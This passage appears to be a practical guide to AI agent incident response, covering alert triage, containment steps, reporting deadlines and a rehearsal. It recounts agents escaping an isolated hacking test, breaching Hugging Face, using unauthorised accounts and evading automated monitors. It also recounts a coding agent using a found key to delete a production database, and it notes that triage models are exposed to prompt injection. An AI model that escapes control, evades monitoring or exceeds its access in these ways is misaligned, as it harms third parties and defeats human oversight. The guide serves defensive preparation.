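Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 95% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Requests | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | About 5,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | About 5,100 |

Only about one alert in 54 is real, even though the detector sounds accurate. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, a day's alerts take about 425 hours to review, which is a full eight-hour shift for 53 people. Someone who dismissed every alert unread would be right 98% of the time, which helps explain why analysts start ignoring them.

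A detector that caught 99% of hostile requests would add only four real alerts a day. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would help far more, because about one alert in six would then be real. A deployer with heavy traffic should therefore compare detectors by false-alarm rate first.

The problem is much smaller for the retailer, whose agent handles 1,000 messages a day. At the same rates, it would get about five false alarms a day and one hostile message every ten days. One employee could read each day's alerts in under half an hour.

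### Deciding which alerts to read first

The large service can rank alerts by what the agent did next. Suppose that 60 of the 95 real alerts, but only 1 in 50 of the false ones, came just before a failed tool call or a sensitive action such as a payment. If analysts start with these 160 alerts, real and false, two people can read them in a day. The other 35 hostile requests did not lead to a sensitive action, so analysts can wait until the next morning to check a sample of the remaining alerts.

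Automatic responses should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. Passing a flagged conversation to staff is a small inconvenience, but closing the account behind every alert could lock out up to 5,000 innocent customers a day. In a better example from OWASP, more than 50 failed content checks from one internet address within ten minutes suspend an access key and notify the person on call. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, an office sharing one address would have to send about 10,000 harmless requests in that time to trigger the rule. But false alarms cluster. A translator working on a crime novel might set off the detector with every page, so customers need a quick way to appeal.

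A language model can help sort alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits one with revealing the July intrusion by separating real signals from daily noise. Analysis agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But a model that reads an attacker's text is itself exposed to prompt injection, and CoSAI warns that attackers may target such tools. A triage model should run in isolation and be able to rank alerts but not close them.

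The detector still misses five hostile requests a day, and more if attackers adapt to it. So the deployer also needs sources of warning that don't depend on recognising hostile text, such as refund totals, planted records, and an address where customers and employees can report anything odd. OWASP also recommends an anonymous channel, which helps when an employee suspects that a colleague's project is leaking data.

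### The response, step by step

When an alert looks real, staff should work through these steps in order:

1. Stop the agent, including its copies and scheduled jobs. Pause it instead of wiping it, and pass waiting customers to staff.
2. Revoke its credentials and any other keys it could have read. A stolen key still works after the agent has stopped.
3. Disable the tools and connectors it used, for other agents as well if they share them.
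4. Preserve evidence. Copy the logs, prompts, stored memory and settings to a place the agent can't reach, and suspend automatic deletion.
5. Clear poisoned memory. Remove notes that the agent based on hostile text, and check whether it passed any to other agents.
6. Roll back the agent's changes.
7. Tell the vendor and the people affected.
8. Restore the service with narrower permissions.

Published advice differs on when to collect evidence. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, while the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends stopping the harm first, with reversible containment. Pausing an agent mostly satisfies both, because it ends the harm without destroying the records. Copying everything first makes sense only if the agent can do no further damage in the meantime. Staff must always copy evidence before clearing memory or rolling anything back, since both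 destroy it.

Staff should be willing to stop an agent on weak evidence. If an unnecessary stop costs $500 in extra work and a delay during a real incident would cost $50,000, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real incident is above 1%. CoSAI's sample chart of responsibilities calls for consulting the legal department before a model goes offline. That is reasonable for a planned shutdown but too slow for an incident in the middle of the night, so whoever is on duty should be authorised to stop the agent on their own.

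Restoring a backup usually erases legitimate changes along with the agent's. If the retailer restored Friday's order database on Monday, it would undo a weekend of false refunds but also lose every genuine order placed since Friday. It should instead use the log to find the changes made under the agent's identity and reverse only those.

The first message to the vendor should go out before step seven, because the vendor may hold logs that it will soon delete, and other customers may be under the same attack. Affected people also need early notice if they can do something to protect themselves. While Hugging Face was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data, it published a notice advising users to replace their access tokens.

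CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring and management approval. The retailer's agent might be limited to looking up orders for two days, then allowed to draft replies for staff to send, and allowed to issue refunds again a week later. The attack should also be added to the saved list of attacks that testers run before every release.

### How these incidents differ from ordinary ones

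When attackers exploit a flaw in ordinary software, engineers can usually reproduce it, and the supplier issues a patch that removes it. But Microsoft points out that with a language model, a prompt that produces harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow. If an attack works 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 attempts to repeat it will all fail. It takes about 60 attempts to bring that chance below 5%, so failing to reproduce an attack is a poor reason to close a case.

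The developer may never release a patch, and the deployer can't repair a rented model. The deployer can switch to another model, keep the hostile source away from the agent, or remove the permission the agent misused. Only removing the permission also protects against the next attack, so reviewers should spend more time on why one failure could do so much damage than on why the model failed.

An agent's explanation of what went wrong is newly generated text, which may sound frank and still be wrong, so investigators should check it against the logs. Staff should not let the agent repair damage it has caused, since it may make things worse.

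Safeguards may also block responders' work, as they did at Hugging Face. According to Forlini, the company's later report identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face advises other companies to find and vet, before they need it, a capable model that they can run on their own computers. Running the model locally also keeps stolen passwords and other evidence in-house. A small company without the hardware for this could instead arrange access in advance through a security firm.

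### What the published guides cover

OWASP and CoSAI both adapt ordinary incident response to AI. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has published a playbook on cooperation between government and industry.

| Guide | Most useful for | What the deployer must add |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, July 2025 | Alert rules, severity scores and lists of people to notify | A plan for accidents |
| CoSAI, October 2025 | Log fields and ways to contain different kinds of system | A plan for accidents |
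| CISA | Sharing information about attacks with government and other companies | The company's own response |

OWASP's severity score is easy to adopt. Staff rate each kind of impact from 1 to 4, and the highest rating sets the severity of the whole incident. If a support agent leaks customer records, the incident is critical even if the agent still answers customers perfectly, whereas averaging the ratings would understate its severity.

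CoSAI is more helpful once the response begins. It suggests resetting memory and isolating sessions for a system with memory, quarantining the sources for a system that searches documents, and disabling tools and tightening permissions for an agent.

Both guides count accidents as incidents but offer little help with them. OWASP's three chapters on particular events and CoSAI's six sample playbooks all deal with attacks. For many companies, an agent deleting the wrong database is at least as likely as an attack, so they will have to write their own plan for accidents. Both guides also run to more than 60 pages, so staff need a single page with phone numbers, the location of the off switch and the eight steps.

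### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to solve an internal test of hacking ability escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call trace it to a test and advise that the test can continue |
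| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal service; they take it offline, preserve its storage and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
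| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03 UTC; responders begin stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The companies compare stolen credentials; OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that the agents also used accounts on four services and says it is notifying their owners |

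OpenAI's first public statement (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. The team did discover the activity inside OpenAI, but the later report shows that OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face only after the victim had gone public. Both companies had kept detailed records of the stolen credentials, and matching these records confirmed the connection within a day.

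Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the alerts that OpenAI failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The false-alarm problem makes the decision of 27 June easier to understand. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so almost every alert from it has an innocent explanation. The staff on call found such an explanation and let the test continue.

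The events of 5 July are harder to excuse. By then responders had proof that agents had taken control of an internal service, and an OpenAI team had known about unauthorised internet access for over a month. But incident response leaders did not yet understand how the agents were communicating with each other or why it mattered. OpenAI treated the problem as a software flaw, blocked the known routes and resumed testing two days later.

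On 19 July, more than five hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the test, and the agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems during that time. Because the test was internal and had no customers, OpenAI could have paused it at once and lost only some research time. Investigating before stopping can be reasonable when a shutdown would interrupt millions of customers.

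OpenAI is now writing rules on which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, who must join the response, and who can pause a test, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Hugging Face, which suffered the intrusion over a weekend, changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Automated alerts alone may not be enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports an independent assessment by METR and Redwood Research, which found that the agents evaded automated checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid humans. People should therefore keep reading a sample of agent activity, including some that raised no alert.

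### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's live database during a routine task, with no attacker involved. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

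The database was on servers run by Railway, a cloud provider. Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found an access key on the user's computer and decided that deleting the stored data would help to fix an unrelated problem. The key gave access to everything in the customer's account. People who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a program using the key could delete data immediately.

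In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes telling Railway about the deletion within ten minutes and still having no answer about recovery after 30 hours. The backups seemed to have disappeared too. But Railway had other copies, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that Railway restored the data, apparently in full. Until the provider has checked every copy, a company in this position should tell customers that the data is unavailable rather than lost.

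No response team could have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds. A delay would have helped, and Railway has now extended its 48-hour delay to deletions by programs. This protects customers from agents' mistakes, whichever model the agents run on. Railway also recommends that agents use its own connector, which has short-lived keys and a fixed set of tools. An agent using it can still run an approved tool on the wrong database, so Railway overstates the protection when it claims that such an agent can't "go rogue".

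Other deployers can prepare by keeping a backup with a different provider, under credentials that no agent can access, and restoring it once as a test. They should also find out how to contact their provider's emergency staff, because even a report made within ten minutes achieves little if nobody at the provider can say what is recoverable.

### Who must be told, and by when

Developers and deployers have different legal duties to report incidents. The table gives the main deadlines as of December 2026.

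| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model developer | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider of the system; a deployer must tell the provider and the authorities immediately | Serious incidents | 15 days for the provider, 10 after a death, 2 for the most widespread harm | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 |
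| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The organisation that decides how to use the data, usually the deployer | Breaches of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours to the regulator; without undue delay to people at high risk | Yes |
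| California data breach law | Businesses that hold residents' data | Theft of certain personal data | 30 days to the people affected | Yes |
| New York data breach law | Businesses that hold residents' data | Unauthorised access to certain personal data | 30 days to the people affected | Yes |

For most deployers, data breach law matters more than AI law. The GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours, including weekends, to report a breach after becoming aware of it. The organisation can report what it knows and add details later, so an unfinished investigation does not justify delaying the report. A vendor that handles data for the deployer must report a breach to the deployer without undue delay, and a good contract sets that deadline in hours.

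The GDPR also covers accidental loss of personal data, so a deletion like the one at PocketOS can be a reportable breach in Europe even if nobody stole anything. All 50 American states have their own breach laws, which mostly concern theft or unauthorised access. CoSAI lists further European rules for banks and critical infrastructure. A company with customers in many places therefore needs a lawyer to list, before any incident, which rules apply to it.

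The laws for developers would have required little in the Hugging Face case. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the threshold in the California and New York laws as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. California's law also covers a loss of control that kills or injures anyone, but nobody was hurt. The Next Web notes that the European duty begins when a developer puts a model on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was never for sale. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and was released the same month, so it is less clear whether the duty applied to it.

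Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version the legislature originally passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the intrusion. A rule that developers must report any break-in by their models to another organisation's systems would have covered this case. A high threshold spares regulators from many trivial reports, but this rule would produce few because these laws cover only a few developers.

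Investigators may also ask for records. By late August, 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve documents, and Alabama's attorney general had sent a subpoena. A company that keeps deleting records on its usual schedule after such a request could face legal trouble even if the incident itself did little harm.

### A one-hour rehearsal

CoSAI recommends a discussion exercise every quarter, with people from different departments. The retailer can run one in an hour, using its test system so that staff actually switch off an agent. A facilitator announces each development, and the other participants may use only the documents and phone numbers they would have during a real incident.

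| Minutes | The facilitator announces | The team must |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | It is 6 p.m. on Friday. A customer has posted a screenshot of a reply from the support agent that contains a stranger's address. | Choose a leader and start a written timeline |
| 5–15 | Two more customers complain. The agent's owner isn't answering the phone. | Stop the test agent, revoke its credentials and record how long both took |
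| 15–25 | An engineer remembers that the login software changed at noon. | Copy the logs, suspend deletion and count the affected conversations |
| 25–35 | The vendor's website offers only a contact form. | Reach a person at the vendor |
| 35–45 | One affected customer lives in France, and a journalist calls. | Work out the reporting deadline, draft a notice and choose one spokesperson |
| 45–50 | The sales director wants the agent back for Saturday. | Decide which permissions it gets and who approves the restart |
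| 50–60 | The exercise ends. | List what went wrong, with an owner and a date for each repair |

If the retailer became aware of the breach at 6 p.m. on Friday, the GDPR deadline is 6 p.m. on Monday. There is no evidence so far of an attacker. The most likely cause is the change to the login software, so replacing the model would not help.

The facilitator should tell the team beforehand that the exercise tests the plan rather than the people, because otherwise the team will hide its difficulties. The next exercise should use another kind of incident, such as a deleted database, and leave out whoever took charge this time. CISA refined its playbook through two such exercises. A company should expect its first exercise to reveal problems such as an outdated phone number or a password that only one person knows.
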